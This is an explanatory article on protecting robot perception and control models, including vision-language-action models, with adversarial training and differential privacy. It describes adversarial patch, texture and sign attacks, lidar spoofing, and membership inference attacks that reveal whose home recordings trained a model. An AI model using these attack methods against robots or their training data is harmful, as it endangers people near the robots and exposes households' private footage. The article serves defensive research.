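# Adversarial training and differential privacy for robot perception and control models

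## What adversarial training and differential privacy protect in a robot

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on altered inputs. A program changes each input, within a set limit, to raise the model's error as much as possible. Differentially private training limits what the finished model can reveal about any single record in its training data, usually by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. Differential privacy began as a rule for answering questions about databases, such as the average bill in a hospital's records, and was later applied to neural networks.

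Engineers have a reason to want both adversarial training and differential privacy in robots, because robots act on camera images in places where other people can change what the camera records, and more and more robots learn from recordings made in private homes.

### The learned parts of a robot

*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) divides a robot's software into perception, navigation and planning, and control. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, planning turns that description into a route, and control turns the route into motor commands. Neural networks took over much of perception first because they are good at finding objects in images. Planning and control long relied on explicit mathematical models, but engineers now train networks for these jobs too, often by reinforcement learning, in which the robot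 tries actions and learns from rewards. A network that maps observations to actions is called a control policy. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes a camera image and a written instruction and returns the robot's next action, so one network serves as both planner and policy.

A hypothetical home robot tidies kitchens with a single arm on a wheeled base. Its maker starts from a VLA model that someone else trained on public robot data, then fine-tunes it (continues the training on new data) with 10,000 demonstrations, 50 from each of 200 homes. Operators recorded the demonstrations by steering the arm through chores. Each one covers a single chore from start to finish and contains the instruction, plus a camera image and the arm's motion at every time step. The robot also has a perception network that finds people and obstacles in camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser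 pulses), and a small driving policy for the wheels, trained by trial and error in a simulator.

The perception network and the driving policy need adversarial training because an attacker who fools either one can cause a collision. The driving policy was not trained on household data, so differentially private training would reduce its accuracy without protecting anyone's privacy. The VLA model needs both defences, and so does the perception network if the maker trained it on footage from the same homes.

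The example's size is realistic. *MolmoAct* (2025), which introduces a robot model, describes 7,730 demonstrations from living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, and the demonstrations in its full dataset average 112 time steps. At that length, the kitchen robot's 10,000 demonstrations hold about 1.1 million images. A commercial service already works in a similar way. Tau Robotics rents out cleaning robots in San Francisco in a pilot open to 1,000 households and trains its AI on video from the robots' cameras, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told CBS that such cameras could capture receipts and bills.

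### The attacker who alters the input

An input attacker tries to make the robot fail by changing what reaches its sensors, without altering its software. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that run on large pretrained models, collects several cases. A small printed patch can sharply lower a VLA model's success rate in both digital and physical tests. Another attack, Tex3D, computes a surface texture for an object the robot handles, so that a long task goes wrong. For the kitchen robot, that object could be a mug with an odd pattern.

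The best-known examples are attacks on road vehicles. Neupane and colleagues recount that in 2020 researchers made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour by subtly altering a speed-limit sign. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a test in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier identified it as 80 km/h. They also report an attack on lidar in which detection models mistook 3D-printed polyhedrons for vehicles. The threat to home robots is real but narrower, because an attacker has to get an object into the home, whereas anyone can reach a road sign. Gong and colleagues also note that such physical attacks depend on visibility, placement and viewing angle.

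Engineers study the problem in a simplified form. Let *x* be an input, say an image, and *y* the right answer for it. An adversarial example is an altered input *x′* that differs only slightly from *x* and that makes the model answer something other than *y*. "Slightly" needs a number, and that number is the perturbation radius γ, the largest change the attacker may make:

‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ γ

The bars denote the size of the change. For images, this is usually the largest change to any one colour value, in steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. With γ = 8, every value may move up or down by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range, which a person barely notices. For lidar, γ can be the maximum distance the attacker may shift a point.

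Such small changes can do so much harm because there are so many of them. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each colour value in an image by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who moves every value by γ in whichever direction worsens the score shifts it by γ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large shift in the score. Deep networks are not linear, but over short distances they behave enough like this model for the same attack to work.

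Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attack within γ. If the kitchen robot's perception network recognises 940 of 1,000 test images, but only 610 after an attacker alters them, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 61%. Each robust accuracy figure applies to one radius and one attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

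These definitions fit robots imperfectly. A printed patch can change a few pixels by any amount, so it falls outside any small γ, and high robust accuracy at γ = 8 doesn't show that a model resists it. A control policy also has no single correct action to score against, since many motions will put a mug in a sink. The relevant measure is whether the robot finishes the task in a closed-loop test, where the model drives the robot or simulator and its errors affect what it sees next.

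### The attacker who studies the finished model

Another kind of attacker, the training-data attacker, wants to know whose recordings were used to train the robot and does not care whether it works. This attacker may own one of the robots, query the model over the internet, or hold a copy of its weights. The basic attack is membership inference, which means guessing whether a given record was in the training data.

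*Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines two versions of the attack, one for a single time step and one for a whole demonstration. Both rely on the fact that a network tends to fit its training records more closely than records it was not trained on. In the simplest attack on a time step, the attacker gives the model the recorded image and instruction, measures how far the model's action is from the recorded one, and guesses that the time step was in the training data if the gap is small. This attack needs no access to the model's internals, and it did far better than chance on the fine-tuned models tested. An attacker with more access can also use the probability that the model assigned to the recorded action.

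Membership inference requires an attacker to already hold the candidate recording, or most of it, but learning that the recording was used in training can itself be a privacy breach. Peng and colleagues give the example of patient-care episodes, where the existence of a recording already reveals something about the patient. Anyone who could reliably reconstruct a family's demonstration from the model could also tell that it was in the training data, so a defence that stops membership inference stops reconstruction too. A household could use membership inference to check whether a company had trained on its footage without permission, but private training, where it works, prevents this check.

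Two measures describe how well the attack works. The attacker gives every candidate a score, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation. The second measure is the true positive rate, the share of members the attacker catches, at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members.

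AUC alone can be very misleading. Suppose an attack recognises 5% of the kitchen robot's demonstrations with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC is about 0.525, which looks harmless, but its true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate is about 5%, which means 500 exposed demonstrations. Measuring the true positive rate at such a low false positive rate requires a large test set. Peng and colleagues tested whole demonstrations on 100 members and 100 non-members. One false alarm would already be a 1% false positive rate, so their figures at 0.1% can only be true positive rates with no false alarms among the 100 non-members.

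### The privacy guarantee

Differential privacy (DP) limits the training-data attacker whatever method that person uses. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google researchers, give the standard definition. Let *D* be a training set and *D′* the same set with one record added or removed. Let *A* be the training procedure. It makes random choices, so the same data can lead to many different models. Let *S* be any collection of possible models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets and every *S*,

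Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the data would have no effect on the model, so it would learn nothing. With a sensible budget, the model can still learn that mugs tend to stand near the sink, because that pattern doesn't depend on any single recording.

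The inequality constrains the attacker's error rates. Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and the attacker wants to know whether one particular demonstration was in the kitchen robot's training data. Let *S* be the set of models for which the attacker answers "yes". If the demonstration is in *D* but not in *D′*, the left side is the true positive rate and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. An attacker with a 1% false positive rate can then have a true positive rate of at most about 2.7%, since e¹ ≈ 2.7. The inequality also limits the AUC to e^ε / (1 + e^ε) when δ is negligible, or about 0.73 here.

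At ε = 8, the guarantee caps an attack's AUC at 0.9997, which rules out almost nothing. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep-learning work usually accepts any ε up to 10. They see advantages even in a weak guarantee, and real attacks may fall far short of the worst case that the inequality describes. Still, the formal guarantee establishes little at budgets this large, so the case for a model's privacy has to rest partly on attacks actually run against it.

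In the worst case, a procedure with allowance δ could expose each record outright with probability δ, so an attacker would expect δ × *n* successes among *n* records. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore repeat the usual advice to keep δ well below 1/*n*. For 10,000 demonstrations, the expected number of exposures in this worst case would be 0.01 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and ten at δ = 10⁻³. The common training methods, which add Gaussian noise, do not fail in this all-or-nothing way.

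A maker who quotes ε must also state the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. If the unit is one demonstration, a household that gave 50 has a far weaker guarantee than the quoted ε. Some researchers define neighbouring datasets by swapping one record, whereas the definition above adds or removes one. At the same ε, a guarantee under swapping is roughly twice as strong.

The differential privacy guarantee suits robots especially well because, once the model is trained, no one can weaken it without going back to the private data. A buyer can run the kitchen robot a million times, log every motion, copy the weights or fine-tune them on other data, and the same (ε, δ) still holds. Training again on the same demonstrations, however, uses up more of the privacy budget.

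### What each defence leaves open

Robust accuracy and differential privacy do not imply each other. Robust accuracy measures how well a trained model performs when its input changes, while the privacy inequality limits how much changing one training record can affect the outcome of training.

Adversarial training therefore gives no privacy. It does not limit how far one demonstration can shape the weights, so a perception network that withstands every change up to γ = 8 may still fit one family's recordings closely enough to expose them. *Robust Privacy* (2026) adds a qualification for certified robustness, a proof that a model's answer stays the same for every input within a given radius. An observer who receives only that answer cannot tell which of those inputs the camera recorded. This helps a person in front of the robot today but not the people in the training recordings, and ordinary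 adversarial training does not provide such a proof.

DP training has the opposite gap, since it covers the 200 homes where the maker recorded demonstrations but not the home where a customer's robot now works. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, that private training bounds leakage about membership in the training data but does not protect a new user's query. Bell (2026) reports in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* that an attacker could still match the inputs of GPT-2 Small, a language model, 100% of the time under private training at ε = 2, 4 and 8. A robot's camera images might be harder to match than short texts, but not because of the DP guarantee.

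In practice, robots often expose their owners in simpler ways than through an attack on a model. Godwin (2026), in *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, reports a server fault that let one user access and control about 7,000 DJI robot vacuums until it was fixed in February 2026. Gong and colleagues describe LidarPhone, an attack that recovers speech in a room from the vibrations that a vacuum's lidar picks up off nearby objects. They also describe studies in which the size and timing of encrypted network traffic revealed a household's cleaning routine. Tau's product exposes homes by design, since its remote supervisors wear virtual-reality goggles and look into customers' homes through the robots' cameras.

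To protect raw recordings and live video, Ponomareva and colleagues rely mainly on data minimisation and access control. Some researchers want to go further and build data minimisation into the sensor. One proposal in Gong and colleagues' survey filters the light before the camera digitises it, discarding whatever the task does not need, so that a full picture of the room never exists.

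## Deciding whose data to protect: frame, demonstration or person

A robot's maker has to choose the privacy unit before training starts, because private training sets its noise to hide one unit. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, computes a gradient for each record, which is the change to the model's weights that would make it fit that record better. It caps the size of each gradient, adds the capped gradients together, and adds enough random noise to the sum to hide any one of them. If it caps the gradient of each camera frame, the noise hides one frame. A maker who later wants to promise that the model hides a whole chore can train again, which uses more of the privacy budget, or convert the guarantee with a formula, which for robot recordings usually gives a guarantee too weak to be useful.

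### Near copies and repeat contributors

*ACoT-VLA* (2026) reports that LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, contains 1,693 demonstrations and 273,465 frames. An average demonstration therefore has about 160 frames, or about 16 seconds at ten frames per second, and each frame is nearly identical to the one before it.

The frame is a poor privacy unit because neighboring frames contain much of the same information. If one frame is removed from a kitchen recording, the frames a tenth of a second before and after it still show the same unpaid bill on the counter. The trained model is almost the same with or without that frame, so the frame-level guarantee holds, but the model may still have learned what is on the bill.

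*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) shows in experiments that related training records can make membership inference easier. The usual proofs that differential privacy limits membership inference assume that training records are independent. When the researchers used a clustering algorithm to choose training records that resembled each other and differed from the rest, ordinary attacks could identify members perfectly, even after private training. That split was artificial, but the attacks also improved in realistic cases, such as when every training record came from one hospital. Humphries and colleagues stress that this does not break differential privacy, which limits what one record contributes but does not stop related records from revealing that record's membership. Frames from one demonstration are surely more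 alike than patients from one hospital.

Whole demonstrations from the same home also repeat each other. In the hypothetical kitchen robot's data, all 50 demonstrations from a household show the same cupboards, and many will show the same people. Blurring faces does not solve this. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to making private synthetic data, that a photo of a kitchen can reveal private things about the home even when every face is blurred.

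Some people also contribute far more data than others. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Enron email collection for experiments. In that collection, the median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. If the unit is one email, the most prolific sender gets by far the weakest protection. A family that uses its robot every day would be in the same position.

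### What fine-tuned robot models leak

In May 2026 Peng and colleagues measured how well an attacker can recognise single time steps and whole demonstrations from a model's training data. They fine-tuned two widely used VLA models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, on four groups of LIBERO tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). In each group they trained on half of the demonstrations (the members), which came to 190 to 226, and held back the other half (the non-members). OpenVLA trained for 25,000 to 40,000 steps with a batch size of 128, so it saw each training frame on the order of a hundred times.

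The table gives the average AUC over the four groups.

| Target | Score the attacker uses | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | Probability the model gives the recorded action | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Time step | Model's confidence in its own action | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Time step | Gap between generated and recorded action | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Demonstration | The same gap, averaged over all steps | 1.00 | 0.97 |
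| Demonstration | Smoothness of the generated motion | 0.999 | 0.61 |

An attack that compares OpenVLA's generated actions with the recorded ones identified 70% of the time steps used in training, at a 1% false positive rate. Averaging the difference between generated and recorded actions over a whole demonstration perfectly separated demonstrations used in training from those that were not, because weak evidence from many steps adds up.

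The smoothness attack works without the recorded actions. The attacker feeds the model a demonstration's images in order, along with the instruction, and measures how much each generated action differs from the one before. OpenVLA generated smoother actions on demonstrations from its training data, so someone with only the video and the instruction could tell that a demonstration had been used for training. This weakness seems specific to OpenVLA, since the attack was only a little better than guessing on π0-FAST and its AUC stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 on π0.5. The averaged action gap worked on all three models, with an AUC of at least 0.9996 on π0.5.

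Leakage appeared early in fine-tuning and grew as the robot's task success improved. On the Spatial tasks, the action-gap attack on single time steps had an AUC of 0.50 before fine-tuning, 0.80 after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 3,000, before levelling off at 0.92 to 0.93. Task success was 60% after 1,000 steps and about 70% at later checkpoints. Stopping at 1,000 steps would therefore lower task success by about ten percentage points and still leave an AUC of 0.80.

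A developer who checks only the model's training loss can miss much of this leakage. OpenVLA picks each part of an action from a fixed set of values. When Peng and colleagues increased that set from 64 values to 512, the score of the attack based on the probability of the recorded action fell from 0.91 to 0.76, but the action-gap attack's score stayed between 0.90 and 0.93.

They also tried five defences on OpenVLA with the Spatial tasks. Adding noise to the actions, rounding them and distorting the camera image all reduced leakage but sharply lowered task success. Choosing actions partly at random, instead of always taking the most likely one, kept success at 72–74% but lowered the AUC only to 0.85. Dropout at run time, which switches off a random share of the network's units each time it acts, worked best, lowering the AUC to 0.72 with 67.2% task success.

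An AUC of 0.72 for one time step can still leave a whole demonstration exposed. If the scores are normally distributed and the 150 or so steps of a demonstration carry only as much evidence as ten independent ones, averaging the scores would raise the AUC to about 0.97. All five defences also act after training and leave the weights unchanged, so an attacker with a copy of the model can turn them off. Peng and colleagues did not test DP-SGD, which changes the weights.

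The results come from simulated tasks and very small training sets, and a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations for only a few passes may leak less. Even so, whole demonstrations were far easier to recognise than single steps, which is a strong reason to want more than a guarantee about single frames.

### From a frame guarantee to a demonstration guarantee

Group privacy is the rule that turns a guarantee for one record into a guarantee for *k* records. Suppose training is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one frame, and an attacker wants to know whether a demonstration of *k* frames was in the data. Let *D*₀ be the dataset with the demonstration, *D*₁ the same dataset with one of its frames removed, and so on to *D*ₖ, which has none of them. Applying the definition to the first pair gives

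Pr[*A*(*D*₀) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] + δ

The same inequality holds between *D*₁ and *D*₂, so it can replace the probability on the right, and each replacement multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After *k* replacements,

Pr[*A*(*D*₀) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^(*k*ε) · Pr[*A*(*D*ₖ) ∈ *S*] + δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((*k*−1)ε))

ε has grown by a factor of *k*, but δ has grown much faster because the terms of the sum grow exponentially. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) gives this sum and a simpler upper bound, *k* · e^((*k*−1)ε) · δ.

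A guarantee that looks excellent for each frame can be empty for a whole demonstration. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 per frame, a demonstration of 150 frames has an ε of 150 × 0.1 = 15. The sum comes to about 31 million, so the demonstration's δ is about 311, or about 4,400 by the simpler limit. No probability exceeds 1, so a guarantee with a δ of 1 or more permits anything.

Part of this failure comes from the formula, which has to hold for every private procedure and gives a loose bound for DP-SGD. In *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, Ganesh (2024) derived exact group guarantees for DP-SGD at a fixed δ. In his tests, ε grew almost in proportion to group size, even at ε values of about 50, while under the general formula it grew exponentially. At one common setting, software based on that formula reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

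In the 150-frame example, exact accounting would reduce δ to a useful level but would not do the same for ε. Ganesh treats *k* times the single-record ε as the minimum for a group of *k* records, which here is 15. At ε = 15, the true positive rate can be up to 3.3 million times the false positive rate, so an attacker who wrongly identifies one non-member in a million as a member could still identify every member. To give the demonstration ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 using the general formula, the maker would need about ε = 0.0067 and δ = 0.000000004 per frame.

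Smaller groups get stronger privacy guarantees. If the unit of privacy is one demonstration, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, a household that contributed 50 demonstrations gets ε = 5 and δ ≈ 0.0014. That guarantee is weak, but it still limits what an attacker can learn about the household.

### Protecting the whole household

The table compares three units of privacy for the kitchen robot's data. The last column multiplies the per-record ε by the number of records and ignores δ, which makes frame-level protection look stronger than it is.

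| Privacy unit | Units in the data | Records from one household | Household's ε if each record has ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 1.1 million | 5,600 | 560 |
| Demonstration | 10,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Household | 200 | 1 | 0.1 |

Some researchers who train perception networks protect a unit even smaller than a frame, a patch of the image, so one home's data spans still more records.

A maker can avoid the conversion penalty by capping the larger unit's gradient directly. In *Differentially Private Video Activity Recognition*, Luo, Zou and colleagues (2023) did this for networks that learn from short segments of video. They averaged the gradients of several segments from each video and capped the average once, so a video counts as one record however many segments it supplies. If they had capped each segment's gradient separately, protecting a whole video would have multiplied the privacy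 budget by the number of segments. Starting from a pretrained network, they reached 81% accuracy on UCF-101, a standard set of action videos, at ε = 5 per video. The same method works for the frames of a demonstration, or for all the demonstrations from a home.

Capping each unit's average gradient makes the guarantee easier to state but does not increase the number of units. The noise has to hide one unit's contribution, while the useful signal comes from all the units together. With 10,000 demonstrations as units, up to 10,000 capped gradients can combine to outweigh the noise, compared with only 200 when the units are 200 households. Each household's gradient is averaged over more data, though, so it is probably more accurate.

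A maker who derives a household's guarantee from one for smaller units can also limit how many records each household contributes. Chua and colleagues tested this on the Enron emails with a small language model and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. At ε = 1 per sender, keeping five emails from each sender gave a perplexity of 34.3, compared with 35.7 for two emails and 35.2 for ten. At ε = 8, ten emails were best. Extra records from the same person add variety but also require more noise, and when ε is small, the harm from the noise soon outweighs the benefit of the variety.

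For robots, the value of extra demonstrations depends heavily on the starting model. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned several VLA models without private training. On the Long tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 63.5% of trials after 25 demonstrations, while the older π0 managed 49.8% after 100. A robot maker who starts from the better model can discard more of each household's recordings. These results don't show that π0.5 would learn from 25 demonstrations under private training, because a model that learns from few examples relies heavily on each one, and private training limits that reliance.

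A recording may also concern several people. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, study this problem with emails, which can expose their recipients as well as their sender. They attribute each email to everyone involved and keep only a subset in which no person has more than a set number of emails. The resulting guarantee covers the contents of every email a person sent or received. Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard in general, so they pick emails with a greedy method.

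In a kitchen, the people involved are the residents, any visitors and the operator who steers the arm. If the household is the unit, the guarantee covers all residents at once, and the maker doesn't need to know who appears in which frame. It does not cover the operators, whose habits of movement are also in the data. Suppose 20 operators each recorded 50 demonstrations in each of ten homes, for a total of 10,000. No home would exceed a limit of 50 demonstrations per person, but each operator would have 500, so applying the limit to operators would leave at most 1,000 demonstrations.

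Protecting visitors' data would require recognising their faces. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of attribution is difficult, and Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues warn that using facial recognition to group images raises its own privacy concerns.

### Choosing the unit

*Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), a paper on the obstacles to using differential privacy, criticizes the lack of detailed guidance for system designers on how to translate privacy risks into a unit of protection. For robot data, a workable procedure is to consider the people first and then the size of the dataset.

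1. **List who could be harmed.** The information at risk includes the inside of homes, identities, preferences and routines, as Gong and colleagues describe in their survey of robot security. For a home robot the list is the residents, visitors and operators. For the driving policy, which learned in a simulator, the list is empty.

2. **Find an identifier that groups each person's data.** For residents, the address is better than a customer account, since two people in one home may have separate accounts. The identifier need not be perfect. If one person has two accounts, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues note, an ε of 1 per account becomes about 2 for that person. Recordings that carry no identifier at all are a worse problem, and the maker has to attach one when collecting the data.

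3. **Count the units.** Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues say that private fine-tuning of large language models typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. Robot datasets are often far smaller. The four LIBERO groups hold between 379 and 454 demonstrations each, as Chand and Villa Floran report, and Tau Robotics' cleaning pilot is open to 1,000 households.

4. **If there are too few units, change the data before shrinking the unit.** One chore from each of 10,000 homes gives as many demonstrations as 50 chores from each of 200 homes, and the household guarantee then costs no more than the demonstration guarantee. This is much the best remedy when the maker has not yet collected the data, although recruiting 10,000 homes is expensive. Otherwise, pretraining on public data lets the private data do less of the work.

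5. **If the household is still out of reach, use the demonstration and state both guarantees.** Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues prefer a unit at least as large as a person, but accept smaller ones in some applications, particularly when the maker also runs realistic attacks on the model. Those attacks should try to recognise whole households as well as single demonstrations. A frame guarantee alone is not good enough, since it fails to protect even one chore.

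The figure of tens of thousands in step 3 is a rule of thumb, and the evidence on smaller datasets is mixed. Zhao and colleagues trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters at ε = 8 on about 7,000 maths problems, with each problem as a unit. When the model learned by trial and error from automatically checked answers, it kept 85–90% of the improvement that training without privacy gave. When it learned by imitating correct solutions, which is closer to how robots learn from demonstrations, it showed no measurable improvement. Private imitation worked on multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to copy a four-token answer. A demonstration is a long sequence of short actions, so it is unclear which result applies to robots.

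For the kitchen robot's existing data, the procedure ends at step 5. There are only 200 households, so the maker would probably train with the demonstration as the unit. At ε = 1 per demonstration, each household's ε is at least 50. The maker should tell the families that the formal guarantee covers a single chore and gives their home as a whole no meaningful protection.

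## Adversarial training of camera and lidar networks

The kitchen robot's perception network has to find people and obstacles even when someone has tampered with what its camera sees. Adversarial training prepares it by repeatedly attacking the training images and then updating the weights to lower the error on the attacked images.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both halves into one objective, which later work still uses. Let θ be the network's weights, *L* the loss (the error measure that training reduces) and *n* the number of training examples:

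min over θ of (1/*n*) · Σᵢ [ max over ‖*x*ᵢ′ − *x*ᵢ‖ ≤ γ of *L*(θ, *x*ᵢ′, *y*ᵢ) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Danskin's theorem justifies alternating between them. If the functions are smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, a weight update computed at the worst input also lowers the whole objective. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly, but in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily.

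### Finding the worst input

Training needs a fast way to find a bad input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

*x′* = *x* + γ · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for each colour value in the image, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate and moves every value by γ in the direction that raises the loss.

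A toy detector reads three pixels, *a*, *b* and *c*, and computes the score 0.10*a* − 0.05*b* + 0.02*c* − 11.4. A positive score means "person". For a person whose pixels are 120, 80 and 200, the score is 0.6, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 65%. The loss falls as the score rises, so the signs of its gradient are minus, plus and minus, the opposite of the weights' signs. With γ = 8, FGSM changes the pixels to 112, 88 and 192. The score drops to −0.76 and the probability to 32%, so the detector misses the person. For a model this simple, FGSM finds the worst input exactly, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out.

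Adversarial training then uses the altered pixels to update the weights. Each weight rises by the learning rate times the remaining error (1 − 0.32 = 0.68) times its pixel value. With a learning rate of 0.00002, the weights become 0.1015, −0.0488 and 0.0226, and the score on the altered pixels rises to 0.02, just enough to detect the person again. In a real network, the next round starts with a new attack, because the old alteration may no longer be the most damaging one.

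Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training, because random changes mostly cancel out. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training, between 86% and 90% after training with random noise of the same size, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

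*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" limits each value to within γ of the original. The attack starts at a random point within the radius. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with γ = 8. The steps add up to 14, more than γ, so the attack has room to change direction.

PGD's extra steps are necessary at a large radius. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples at γ = 8, the network fitted the narrow set of alterations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. At a small radius the loss is close to linear, so FGSM is good enough. Seven PGD steps add seven passes through the network for each ordinary one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. "Free" adversarial training avoids most of the extra computation by using each gradient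 computation to update both the image and the weights.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the number of attack steps used in testing. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and always reached similar losses, which suggested that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Adding other attacks only slightly lowers the measured accuracy. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) lists a network trained in the same way that scored 56.1% against twenty-step PGD and 52.6% against AutoAttack, a bundle of four different attacks. A robust accuracy measured with PGD alone is probably a few points too high.

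### What robustness costs, and two ways to lower the price

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Network size matters a lot in PGD training. Their smallest networks could learn the task from unaltered images, but when trained on PGD examples they put every image in the same class.

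Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a simple example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, divided into strips of width γ that alternate between two labels. A classifier that labels every unaltered point correctly has zero robust accuracy, because an attacker can push any point into the next strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both standard and robust accuracy. The example proves only that a conflict can exist, and real images are rarely arranged this way.

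Their training method, TRADES, lets the engineer choose a point on this trade-off. It minimises

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β · max over ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ γ of *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*))

where *f*(*x*) is the network's output. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The other term penalises any difference between the answers to the unaltered and the attacked input, and β sets its weight. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. Most of the gain came early: at β = 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%. Since the penalty does not involve the correct answer *y*, a robot maker can also compute it on unlabelled video, which is far cheaper to collect.

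Overfitting is a large part of the remaining problem. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* describes a CIFAR-10 network that, after 200 passes through the data, resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of new ones. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy stays below ten points. The larger gap also makes membership inference easier. Robust accuracy on new images peaked around pass 103, so the simplest remedy is to measure robust accuracy on a validation set regularly and keep the checkpoint that scores highest.

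Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images. In each round, the program crafts adversarial examples, shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch, computes the training update at the shifted weights, and then removes the shift. The shift in each layer is limited to a fraction of the norm of that layer's weights, typically 0.1% to 1%. Training this way favours weights that still work well when changed slightly, and such weights tend to stay robust on new images. Adding AWP to TRADES raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1% to 56.2% and clean accuracy from 84.7% to 85.4%. AWP added about 8% to the time of ordinary adversarial training.

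### Choosing what the attacker may change

The objective protects a network against a set of changes that the engineer chooses beforehand. For a robot, this choice probably matters more than the choice between TRADES and its alternatives. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) divides attacks on robot vision into digital ones, which alter the image data directly, and physical ones, which alter objects or the scene. Its examples of physical attacks include repainting vehicles, altering road surfaces and projecting phantom objects.

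Letting every pixel change by up to γ is the easiest and most studied choice of perturbation. Taken literally, it assumes an attacker with access to the camera's data, because nobody can control every pixel that precisely by changing the physical scene. An attacker with that access has simpler ways to cause harm. Training on these perturbations is still worthwhile because it also gives some protection against physical attacks.

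A printed patch requires a different set of allowed changes. The attacker may change the pixels inside a small region by a large amount but may not change the rest, so the attacked image is *x* + *M* · δ, where δ is the change and *M* is a mask with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere. PGD works as before, but the program must also choose where to put the patch.

Lidar perturbations are measured in metres. Allowing each reading to shift by up to 5 cm covers sensor noise and slightly unusual surfaces. It does not cover objects that appear or disappear, such as the 3D-printed shapes that detectors mistook for vehicles, because these change a few readings by several metres.

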